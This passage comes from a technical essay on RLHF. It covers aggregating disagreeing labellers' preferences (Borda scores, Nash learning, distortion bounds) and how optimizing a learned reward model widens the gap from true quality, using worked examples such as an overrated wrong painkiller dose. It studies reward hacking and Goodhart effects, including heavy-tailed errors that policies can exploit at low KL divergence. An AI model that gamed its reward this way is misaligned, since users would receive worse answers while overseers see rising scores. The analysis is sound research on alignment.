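A different fitting rule wouldn't solve the problem in general. A population in which every user valued A at 0.10 more than B would also produce the 52.6 percent in the 70/30 example, and in that population A is the better answer. No analysis of single comparisons between A and B can distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labellers always choose the response they value more, no deterministic algorithm can recover even the order of average values from unlimited anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous curve that links differences in value to choices.

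The form of the question limits what more comparisons can reveal. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers a population in which half of the users have some set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, however strong those tastes are. For instance, suppose half of the users value a long answer at t, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −t, while the other half have the reverse values. A labelling firm that asks each person for one comparison will get a 50 percent split on every pair, whether t is 0 or 10.

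Asking each person to pick the best of all three answers does reveal t. The share that picks the medium answer is 1/(e^t + 1 + e^(−t)), which is 33 percent if t = 0 (people don't care about length), 24 percent if t = 1 and 5 percent if t = 3. Two comparisons by the same person, long with medium and medium with short, also reveal t. If people make the two choices independently, the chance that someone picks the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times is 50 percent at t = 0, 61 percent at t = 1 and 91 percent at t = 3.

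If each user makes one choice among three or more responses, an unlimited number of users is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues take this general result from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. It requires that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary enough across the responses shown, that the responses shown to a user don't depend on that user's tastes, and that extreme tastes are sufficiently rare. Many two-way comparisons per user would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features. For the reward model with 4,096 features mentioned earlier, that means thousands of varied comparisons from every labeller.

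The practical gain looks smaller than the theory might suggest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, and a separate model was trained for each type that the algorithm inferred. For the opposite types, the best of these models predicted preferences with 52 and 55 percent accuracy when users chose between two options, and with 58 percent for each type when they chose among three. For the third type, accuracy fell from 65 to 63 percent. Models trained with the true types known reached 71 to 77 percent. Identification means that unlimited data would reveal the population's preferences, but the simulations had a limited number of users.

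All of these results also assume that how consistently people choose shows how strongly they feel, and more comparisons can't test that assumption. Someone who picks the longer answer 95 percent of the time is treated as caring roughly three times as much about length as someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. But the second person may care just as much and read less carefully.

### Training directly on richer data

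Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy's implied reward to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Because it uses the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, its implied reward has the same Borda order. Shirali and colleagues examine how far additional information about labellers could correct this in a method that still optimizes the policy directly.

Their first repair needs only pairs of answers from the same person. Expanding the logistic function around the average reward difference d gives

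share preferring y to z ≈ σ(d) + ½·σ″(d)·V,

where V is the variance of the difference across users. Ordinary DPO omits the second term. Data with two labels per person make it possible to estimate V, which anonymous single comparisons can't do for any of the usual kinds of estimator. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary DPO favored a compromise between the types, whereas the corrected version favored the responses that were best on average.

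The correction doesn't help in the 70/30 example. Because σ″(d) is zero when d is zero, a share above one half still implies that A is ahead for any moderate V. With the paper's estimate of V, the correction raises A's lead from 0.10 to about 0.17, but B should lead by 0.20. B is the better answer because the minority feels strongly and the majority only mildly, and the variance doesn't capture that asymmetry.

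The second repair assumes that a member of every user type labels every pair. This allows an exact solution because σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d. If each type u chooses independently between y and z with reward difference d_u, the odds that all choose y rather than all choose z are the product of these ratios, e^(Σd_u). Among unanimous panels, the log-odds of y over z are therefore the number of types times the average reward difference. A loss that uses only these panels recovers the best policy.

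A panel of ten that mirrors the 70/30 population has seven members who mildly prefer A and three who strongly prefer B. The differences sum to 7·1 − 3·3 = −2, so B wins 88 percent of the unanimous panels, which correctly ranks B above A. But only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this form that recovers the best policy must discard every panel with a disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids discarding this data, but it costs more and requires the developer to know each labeller's type.

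### Reward models that can't fit every response

The Borda result assumes that each response has its own score, which can be set freely. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, which can break guarantees that even the Borda rule provides. One such guarantee is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that a reward linear in fixed features can violate unanimity under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other losses. Later work extended this result to richer classes of model.

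A reward model whose only feature is length shows how this happens. For example, a prompt might have three answers, of 20, 30 and 200 words, where the 30-word answer is the 20-word one with a redundant clause added. Every labeller prefers the 20-word answer to the 30-word one, and the 200-word answer to both. If the weight on length starts at zero, each comparison pushes it in proportion to the winner's length minus the loser's. With equal numbers of each comparison, the total push is proportional to −10 + 180 + 170 = 340. The fitted weight is therefore positive, and the model scores the 30-word answer above the 20-word one, although every labeller prefers the shorter of the two.

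Here the users agree completely, so averaging over different tastes doesn't cause the error. More labels would only confirm the positive weight, so the error is part of the difference between r∞ and r*. A richer set of features would remove it in this case, but developers can't tell in general which features are missing. A held-out set of near-unanimous comparisons would still expose some of these errors.

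### How much value can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average value a training method can lose when users disagree. A method's distortion is the average value of the best policy divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, given unlimited comparisons and the worst-case population. Each user assigns an answer y a value u(y) between 0 and 1, and picks y over z with probability σ(s·(u(y) − u(z))). The parameter s (β in the paper) sets how sharply choices respond to values. If users would pick an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 in 1 percent of comparisons, s = log 99 ≈ 4.6.

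No method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses. At s = 4.6, D is 2.34, so the best guarantee is about 43 percent of the achievable average value. The proof uses a population whose comparisons are all coin flips. For example, let about 19 percent of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81 percent value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair then splits evenly. The special response has an average value of 0.19, the others 0.08, and no amount of data will show which one it is.

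Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. It searches, without fitting a reward, for a policy whose responses no other permitted policy can beat on average in pairwise comparisons. The main bounds from Gölz and colleagues follow.

| Method | No limit on drift from π0 | KL limit on drift from π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |
| Nash learning | D(s) | D(s) |
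| Reward-based training (RLHF, DPO) | Above D(s), and at least about s when s is large; at most D(s)² | Can grow exponentially with s; no bound at all for some ways of pairing responses |

At s = 4.6, the upper limit for reward-based training without a drift limit is about 5.5.

The limit on drift is meant to keep the policy where the reward is accurate, but it makes the worst case worse. The proof relies on a mismatch between the responses that labellers compare and those that the policy can produce. Suppose s = 4.6 and there are three responses, a, b and c. For 96 percent of users, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.22 and b is worth 0. The other 4 percent value only b, at 1. If labellers nearly always compare a or b with c, then b wins 4.9 percent of its comparisons and a only 4.6 percent, so b gets the higher reward. But π0 almost never produces c, so the KL limit restricts the policy to a and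 b, and it moves to b, even though a has five times the average value of b and would win 70 percent of direct comparisons with it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the compared responses come from π0 itself.

These guarantees cover the worst population and don't estimate the loss in a typical one. Dividing the values in the 70/30 example by 3 puts them on the paper's scale with s = 3, where D(3) = 1.66, but the actual ratio is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. Nash learning does no better here than a fitted reward, since with two responses both follow the majority and choose A. A ratio also depends on what counts as zero value, so adding a constant to everyone's values changes the distortion but not the regret.

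Serving different answers to different groups can reduce the loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and guarantees D(s), in the limit, for every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1 or less. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But the system has to know which groups a user belongs to, and the stronger guarantee depends on groups that predict taste.

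### Labellers who differ from users

So far we have assumed that the labellers are a random sample of the users. Developers hire the labellers and write their instructions, so there is no particular reason to expect that assumption to hold. If the labellers' mix of tastes differs from the users', the comparisons converge to the labellers' Borda scores rather than the users'.

In the sleep example, 75 percent of labellers preferred the structured plan to the single sentence. With the values given earlier, only about 60 percent of users would. If a pool chooses the plan 75 percent of the time, 32 percent of its members would want a quick tip, compared with 60 percent of users. The fitted difference of 1.1 therefore combines two errors. The logistic curve shrinks the users' true average difference from 0.7 to 0.39, and the unrepresentative pool then raises it to 1.1. Neither error changes the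 ranking here, but if 80 percent of the pool had wanted a quick tip, the single sentence would have ranked first.

The instructions given to labellers can matter at least as much as the number of comparisons. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labellers judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted one reward model to the helpfulness comparisons, one to the harmlessness comparisons, and one to both. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into harmful output. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 percent of the pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 percent, and the combined model in 25.1 percent. On ordinary prompts, however, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful response higher only 49.5 percent of the time, which is about chance.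 Collecting more labels under either set of instructions would not make these models agree.

This experiment measures the effect of which question labellers answered, while the Pew data give some indication of the effect of who answers. Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. By estimated value, "not at all likely" ranked first among Republicans but second among people who gave no party leaning, so a panel from one group would have misrepresented the other. Neither the experiment nor the survey compares a developer's labellers with its users, which would require showing both groups the same pairs of responses.

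If developers record the relevant characteristics of labellers and know how common these are among users, they can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, or for habits that labellers share whatever their background, such as giving higher ratings to answers that agree with their own opinions.

### Which aggregate should be the target?

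All of these errors are errors relative to the average value, r*. Someone who rejects that target would count different things as mistakes. In the 70/30 example, five candidates lead to four different policies:

| Target | Chance of giving A | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0% | 0.90 |
| Borda score | 100% | 0.70 |
| Majority-based lottery (Nash learning) | 100% | 0.70 |
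| Proportional to population | 70% | 0.76 |
| Preference matching | 52.6% | 0.79 |

The last column judges every rule by the first rule's standard, so it can't settle which one is right.

Shirali and colleagues argue for **average value** by ruling out alternatives. Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all of someone's rewards, so a sensible target shouldn't depend on one. For example, if one user values A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 3, a rule that maximizes the value to the worst-off user is indifferent between A and B. Adding 1 to all of the first user's values makes the rule select B, while adding 1 to all of the second user's instead makes it select A. Under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of individual rewards avoids this dependence, and equal weights are the natural choice.

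The argument includes no method for comparing one person's units with another's. B wins in the 70/30 example because the minority's 3 is three times the majority's 1. If every user's values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A would win 0.7 to 0.3. But rescaling would ignore real differences in the stakes, such as when a few students badly need information about financial aid that the rest find mildly distracting. Without rescaling, a small group with extreme preferences can decide the outcome, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues themselves regard the choice of aggregate as a social and policy question.

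A developer who adopts the **Borda score** as the target can keep the existing training procedure, and the error that disagreement causes in the ranking disappears by definition. The Borda score also rewards broad acceptability, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so a response that nobody strongly objects to can beat one with narrower but more devoted support. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones and a third slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary has the highest Borda score, although its average value is 1 and the other two each average 1.33. Whether choosing the medium summary is a sensible compromise or a mediocre one depends on the use.

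The influence of alternatives that nobody wants seems harder to defend. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda score even though three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two.

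A **maximal lottery** would choose blue. It is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in an average pairwise vote, and Nash learning converges to it when there is no drift penalty. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always returns it. If the majorities form a cycle, for example if red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, the lottery spreads its probability over those responses, equally if the margins are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that this is the only probabilistic voting rule to satisfy suitable versions of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no ordinary voting rule can meet them all. The lottery is also optimal by the distortion criterion, and it doesn't depend on which pairs labellers compared most often, provided they compared all of them. But a majority of 51 percent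 always decides the vote, however weak its preference, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of a response can still affect the result.

**Proportional rules** give each group its preferred answer in proportion to its size, so no group is shut out completely. One way is to fit several reward models that together reproduce the observed shares, train a policy on each and draw one at random for each query. Halpern and colleagues note that this mixture preserves variety over repeated use, which may be especially useful in creative work. It's less attractive for an individual query, because someone who wants A will get B 30 percent of the time. Proportional rules also face the identification problem. A population in which 52.6 percent always prefer A and 47.4 percent always prefer B would produce the same comparisons as the 70/30 population, so a developer who fitted the first to data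 from the second would serve the wrong proportions.

A simpler target based on the comparisons is **preference matching**, in which the policy gives each response as often as people choose it. With a Bradley–Terry reward, this means π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). The tilted policy has this form only if π0 is uniform and η = 1. If π0 gives A 90 percent of the time, then at η = 1 the tilted policy gives A 91 percent of the time, though only 52.6 percent of labellers prefer it.

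Supporters of matching want to prevent preference collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few high-reward responses while the preferences behind the reward remain divided. In the 70/30 example, if π0 gives A and B equally often, the limit reward's lead of 0.10 for A makes the policy produce A 53 percent of the time at η = 1, 74 percent at η = 10 and 96 percent at η = 30. A nearly even split among people becomes near-uniform output. Judged by average value, this concentration is harmful only because it favors the wrong answer, and users would have gained from it if the reward had put B ahead. For someone who wants the model's answers to reflect the range of views in the population, concentration is a failure even when the reward is exactly right.

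Matching copies people's mistakes along with their disagreements. If a user picks the better of two answers only 75 percent of the time because she reads quickly, a policy that matches her choices will give her the worse one a quarter of the time. The problem gets worse with open-ended text. An answer with a reward 10 units above gibberish gets about 22,000 times the weight of any one string of gibberish, but there are far more than 22,000 such strings, so a policy that matched preferences over all possible texts would produce mostly gibberish. Any workable version has to restrict the responses first, usually to those that are plausible under π0, so the result again depends on π0.

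## Why does optimization widen the gap?

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. The reference policy π0 gives a vague answer 60 percent of the time, a correct answer 38 percent of the time, and a confident, neatly formatted answer with the wrong dose 2 percent of the time. The population reward r* is 0 for the vague answer, 1 for the correct one and −2 for the wrong dose. The learned reward r̂ equals r* for the first two answers, but labellers rarely saw the third, and r̂ is 2 for it.

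The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(η·r̂) and rescales. As the optimization strength η increases, the averages move apart:

| η | Share of wrong-dose answers | Average learned reward | Average population reward | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 24% | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.73 | −1.22 | 2.95 |

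The function r̂ is the same in every row, and its error on the wrong dose is always 4. The average error grows because the policy gives the wrong dose more often.

### The covariance identity

For a single prompt, the log-probability of a response y under the tilted policy is log π0(y) + η·r̂(y) − log Z, where Z is the normalizing sum. The derivative of log Z with respect to η is E_η[r̂], the average score of the policy's own responses. Therefore

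dπ_η(y)/dη = π_η(y)·(r̂(y) − E_η[r̂]).

A response gains probability when it scores above the policy's current average, and it gains in proportion to the probability it already has. Multiplying by r*(y) and adding over all responses gives the rate at which true quality changes:

dE_η[r*]/dη = E_η[r*·(r̂ − E_η[r̂])] = Cov_η(r*, r̂).

The covariance between r̂ and true quality is measured over responses from the current policy. While it is positive, a little more optimization helps users. True quality peaks when the covariance falls to zero. With many prompts, the rate at which true quality changes is the average of the covariances within each prompt, so whether r̂ compares answers to different prompts correctly doesn't matter.

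Replacing r* with r̂ turns the covariance into the variance of r̂, which is never negative, so the average learned reward keeps rising as long as the policy still produces responses with different scores. The difference between the two averages grows at the rate Cov_η(r̂ − r*, r̂), the covariance of the error with the score. This covariance is usually positive because the error is part of the score, so responses with high scores tend to be overrated.

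In the painkiller example, the covariance is 0.16 at η = 0 and −0.06 at η = 1. It crosses zero at about η = 0.82, where the average population reward reaches its maximum of 0.42. At first, most of the variation is between vague and correct answers, which r̂ ranks correctly. As vague answers become rarer, more of the variation is between correct answers and answers that give the wrong dose, which r̂ ranks in the wrong order. From about η = 1.47, users are worse off than with no preference optimization, even though the learned reward has more than doubled by then.

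A developer who checked r̂ against users' values before training would have found a correlation of 0.50 among responses from π0. If all three answers were equally common, the correlation would be −0.65. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this breakdown of correlation in its account of reward hacking, which means raising a proxy without raising the true reward. In its traffic simulation, the policy that hacks the proxy makes cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so their behaviour gave almost no information about how accurately the proxy would score it.

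One can also compute the total change from the reference policy alone. Let w(y) = π_η(y)/π0(y), the factor by which optimization multiplies each probability. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that

E_η[r*] − E_π0[r*] = Cov_π0(r*, w).

The proof takes one line, since E_η[r*] = E_π0[r*·w] and w has mean one under π0. With r̂ in place of r*, the formula lets a developer forecast the gain in learned reward before training. In tests on summarization and safety prompts, the forecast typically stabilized with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though it needed more at high optimization strength, where a few high-scoring samples carry most of the weight. Forecasting the gain for users would require knowing how much users value the same samples, and the samples would have to include the rare answers that the optimized policy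 will often produce.

### Does quality always rise and then fall?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under conditions on how the policies vary with optimization strength, the derivative of true reward changes sign at most once. More optimization then always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a threshold and then hurts. For the tilted policy, true reward has a single peak if the average population reward of responses with a given score rises and then falls as the score increases. The painkiller example meets this condition because r* rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to −2 as r̂ goes from 0 to 2.

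Without such a condition, quality can recover after falling. Suppose π0 also gives an excellent answer one time in a million, with a learned reward of 3 and a population reward of 1. The average population reward still peaks near η = 0.82 and falls to −1.81 at η = 6, but it rises to 0.67 by η = 12. The chance that such an answer exists is still a poor reason to keep training while quality falls.

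True reward often doesn't fall as a proxy is optimized more strongly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated small decision problems, such as walks on a grid, with a random true reward for each. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions, and optimized each proxy at increasing strength. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points. This frequency depends on how they generated the problems and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

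One explanation is geometric. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is linear in the point, so steepest ascent on the proxy reward moves in a straight line until it meets a face, then turns to stay on it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the first stretch normally raises both. After a turn, the new direction can still raise the proxy but lower the true reward.

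We can also view the covariance under the tilted policy as a comparison of directions, with each response weighted by its current probability. The correlation of 0.50 under π0 corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. As η increases, the angle passes 90 degrees because the weights change, though neither reward does.

The method of optimization matters as well as its strength. Applied to the same painkiller answers, best-of-N reaches an average population reward of 0.64 at N = 4, while the tilted policy reaches 0.42 at best. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so it raises the probability of the wrong dose at most N-fold. Tilting also uses the size of the scores, and the wrong dose scores so high that tilting multiplies its probability by exp(2η) before rescaling. But at N = 64, best-of-N gives the wrong dose 73 percent of the time, and the average falls to −1.18.

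### A bound on the average error

The calculation that gave the tilted policy also limits how much error a policy can pick up. For any function g of the response, E_π[g] − KL(π‖π0) is at most log E_π0[exp(g)], because the tilted policy for g attains exactly that value and no policy does better. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Taking g = t·|r̂ − r*|, for any positive number t, and rearranging gives

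E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ (KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(t·|r̂ − r*|)]) / t.

A policy that stays close to π0 in KL divergence can therefore have a large average error only if the second term is large. For the painkiller answers, the best choice of t gives limits of 0.58, 1.38 and 3.11 at η = 1, 2 and 4, while the actual errors are 0.33, 0.97 and 2.95. If the signed error r̂ − r* is normally distributed under π0 with standard deviation τ, the corresponding upper bound on the rise in its average is τ·√(2·KL).

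A developer can measure the KL divergence but not the second term, which contains r*. Even a developer who could ask the whole population to value a sample of responses might miss most of the second term. Suppose r̂ is exact except on one response in 10,000, where it is too high by 20. This response adds only 0.002 to the average error under π0, but at t = 1 it makes the second term 10.8, because the term averages an exponential of the error. A sample of 1,000 responses would not include this response nine times out of ten, and the developer would then estimate the term as zero.

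Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the tilted policy's gain in the learned reward r̂ is exactly (KL(π_η‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_η))/η, so no such bound is needed for r̂. A developer can therefore calculate how much a given amount of drift has raised the score, but cannot know as precisely how much of that increase is error.

### Light and heavy tails

The Donsker–Varadhan bound is useful only if the exponential average is finite for some t, which depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), and a light tail otherwise. If the tail is heavy, that average is infinite for every t, so the bound places no limit on the error.

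If the error e = r̂ − r* is independent of r* under π0, increasing the optimization strength η never lowers true quality, as long as the tilted policy exists. The tilting factor exp(η·r̂) splits into exp(η·r*)·exp(η·e), so r* and e remain independent under the tilted policy. Their covariance therefore stays zero, and Cov_η(r*, r̂) equals the variance of r*, which can't be negative.

Suppose r* and e are independent and normal, each with variance 1. At strength η, the tilted policy raises average r* by η and average r̂ by 2η, so half of the apparent gain is real. Users get 71 percent of the gain that a perfect reward would have given them for the same KL divergence. As η increases, the gap between the two averages grows without limit, but average r* keeps rising too, so a widening gap does not by itself show that optimization has started to do harm.

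*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If r* has no upper limit, and r* and the error are independent and light-tailed, expected true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. When the error is heavy-tailed, the paper proves that for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an expected learned reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε.

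The proof constructs such a policy from π0 by choosing a high score s and a constant c, then raising the chance of a response scoring above s to c/s while leaving the relative probabilities on each side of s unchanged. These responses add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/s)·log(1/F̄(s)), where F̄(s) is the chance that a response from π0 scores above s. If the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(s)) grows more slowly than s, so this bound goes to zero as s increases.

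For instance, suppose F̄(s) = s^(−3) and c = 10. With s = 10,000, the new policy gives a response scoring above s once in 1,000 queries. This raises the average learned reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. With s = 1,000,000, such responses appear once in 100,000 queries and the divergence falls to 0.0003, but the average learned reward still rises by about 15. Users would hardly notice any change. If F̄(s) were e^(−s), the same construction would raise the average by about 10, but at a divergence of about 10, however large s was.

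Kwa and colleagues also show that a language model can carry out this construction one token at a time. If r* is light-tailed, they show, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is close to zero. The model can therefore reach a very high learned reward at a KL divergence near zero without raising the average of r*.

This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, the learned reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which leaves room for real gains. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a target value. In their toy model, a policy can exploit the reward more severely at the same divergence only by exploiting it less often or by letting the quality of its responses fall. Once the learned reward is high, letting quality fall raises the reward much more than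 exploiting it less often does, so they think users will likely end up with almost no gain.

Selection alone produces the same contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, with error independent of r*. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and r* a much lighter one, the average r* of the selected responses returns to its average under π0 as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error on an ordinary response. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and r* has no upper limit, the average r* of the selected responses grows without limit.

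A model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so no reward on them can strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. They sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous.

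Researchers also searched for strings that the larger model scores unusually highly. Responding with the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

Light tails alone don't protect users, however. Kwa and colleagues had to reconcile their measurements with an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which true quality fell. They favor the explanation that the error depends on r*, but allow that reward models they didn't test may have heavy tails.

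The paper gives an example of how such dependence can matter. Let r* be standard normal, and let r̂ contain an error only when r* lies between −1 and 1, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is unbiased at every level of r* and has a light tail. But nearly all extremely high scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never pushes the average r* much above 1. (The limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because among the responses with errors, those with r* near 1 reach a high threshold most easily.) If the errors occurred only when r* was between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than an average response from π0. In the painkiller example, too, the only answer with an error is the one that users value least.

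### Which errors matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, isolate the effect of where errors lie. They assume that r*, among responses from π0, is uniform between 0 and 1, and that r̂ is a rearrangement of it: some function f turns each value of r* into a score, and the scores are also uniform. The KL divergence of the tilted policy then depends only on η, so one can compare different errors at the same drift. The expected population reward is

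∫ f⁻¹(u)·e^(ηu) du / ∫ e^(ηu) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1.

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true value of a response with score u. The weight on this value grows exponentially with u, so when η is large, the result depends almost entirely on the true values of the highest-scoring responses.

The paper's test reverses the ranking within the best or the worst part of the responses and leaves the rest correct. Applying the formula to a reversal of one half gives these averages:

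| η | Ranking correct | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

One faulty reward reverses the order of the worst half of responses, and the other reverses the order of the best half. With the first, users lose a little at moderate optimization strength and almost nothing as it increases. With the second, quality rises, peaks and then falls back towards its starting level. Zhang and colleagues find that a proxy that ranks only the top 10 percent of responses correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate drift.

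Since r̂ is a function of r*, two equally good answers always get the same score, so the setup can't represent a reward that scores answers higher for padding. Scores also can't exceed the fixed range, which rules out the heavy tails above. The painkiller example also shows why "top" has to refer to the learned score. The wrong dose is at the bottom by r* and at the top by r̂, so a developer who checked only answers that people had already judged excellent would never examine it.

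Zhang and colleagues then tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on rubrics, which are weighted checklists that a language model applies to each answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so its judgments stood in for the true reward. The most informative comparison is between rubrics that GPT-4.1 refined by contrasting two good answers and rubrics it refined by contrasting two better answers from a stronger model.

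| Rubrics refined with | Agreement with judge, stronger answers | Agreement with judge, weaker answers | Win rate after training, health prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair of better answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |

The second set of rubrics was slightly less accurate on weak answers but produced the better model, as the theory predicts. Ties counted as disagreement, which partly explains why agreement on the stronger answers was below 50 percent. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the trained model.

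Win rate doesn't always rise with agreement on the stronger answers. Refining the rubrics with four pairs from a more diverse set of strong models, rather than four pairs from one model, raised the win rate from 31.4 to 34.4 percent but lowered agreement on the stronger answers from 49.2 to 47.9 percent. The judge also wrote the rubrics, so the experiment leaves out any difference between labellers and users.

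### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

Developers test reward models on held-out data before using them, and a low error seems to indicate that the resulting policy will be good. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. It calls a distribution of training data safe, for a given permitted error ε and regret L, if for every reward function with an average error of at most ε on that distribution, every policy that is optimal for that reward function has regret below L.

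Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01, and a bad policy, with regret of at least L, gives responses that make up less than 1 percent of the training distribution. A reward function that gives 1 to all of these responses and equals r* everywhere else is wrong by at most 1 on less than 1 percent of the data, so its average error is below ε and it passes the test. The bad policy earns the highest possible reward on every prompt, so it is optimal for this reward function, but its regret under r* is still at least L. The training distribution is therefore unsafe.

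More varied data can't always solve this. If more than 100 bad policies have no responses in common, any data distribution must put less than 1 percent of its weight on the responses of at least one of them, so every distribution is unsafe. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A model can phrase a harmful answer in countless styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and no dataset can cover every one of them well.

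A training distribution that gives every response some probability is provably safe if the error ε in the learned reward is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the least likely response, and that probability is tiny for a language model.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. The learned reward an answer needs to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while its share of the test data falls in direct proportion to its rarity. Suppose π0 gives a second wrong-dose answer once in a million times. At η = 1, a learned reward of about 14.4 would make it half of the tilted policy's output. If its population reward is −2, overscoring it this much adds only 0.000016 to the average error under π0. An answer a million times rarer would need only about twice the learned reward, roughly 28, and would add a negligible amount to the average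 error.

Comparison data are even less sensitive to this mistake than scores are. When both responses are drawn from π0, only about two pairs in a million include the rare answer, so a reward model could be wrong about every such pair and still predict the labellers' choices almost perfectly. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for standard RLHF, with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. The result requires every prompt to have some response with a low true reward and a sufficiently small probability under π0. They expect this to hold in practice because a language model concentrates its probability on a tiny fraction of possible texts.

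Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when r* and r̂ are both bounded, the true reward lost by optimizing r̂ is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under π0. This is compatible with the preceding result because the constant depends on the strength of the penalty. If learned rewards must lie between 0 and 5, then at η = 1 no response can become more than e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely as it was under π0, so a one-in-a-million answer stays below 0.015 percent. At η = 4 the limit is e^20, nearly 500 million, which is too large to restrict that answer's probability.

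The main objection to Fluri and colleagues' theorem is that it concerns the worst reward function that could have low held-out error. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a function. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that neural networks often do better than worst-case analysis suggests. A network that has learned to penalize wrong doses in English answers may well penalize them in answers full of emojis too. Still, the theorem shows that low held-out error is not a guarantee without a further argument about how the reward model generalizes.

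### When would the result be catastrophic?

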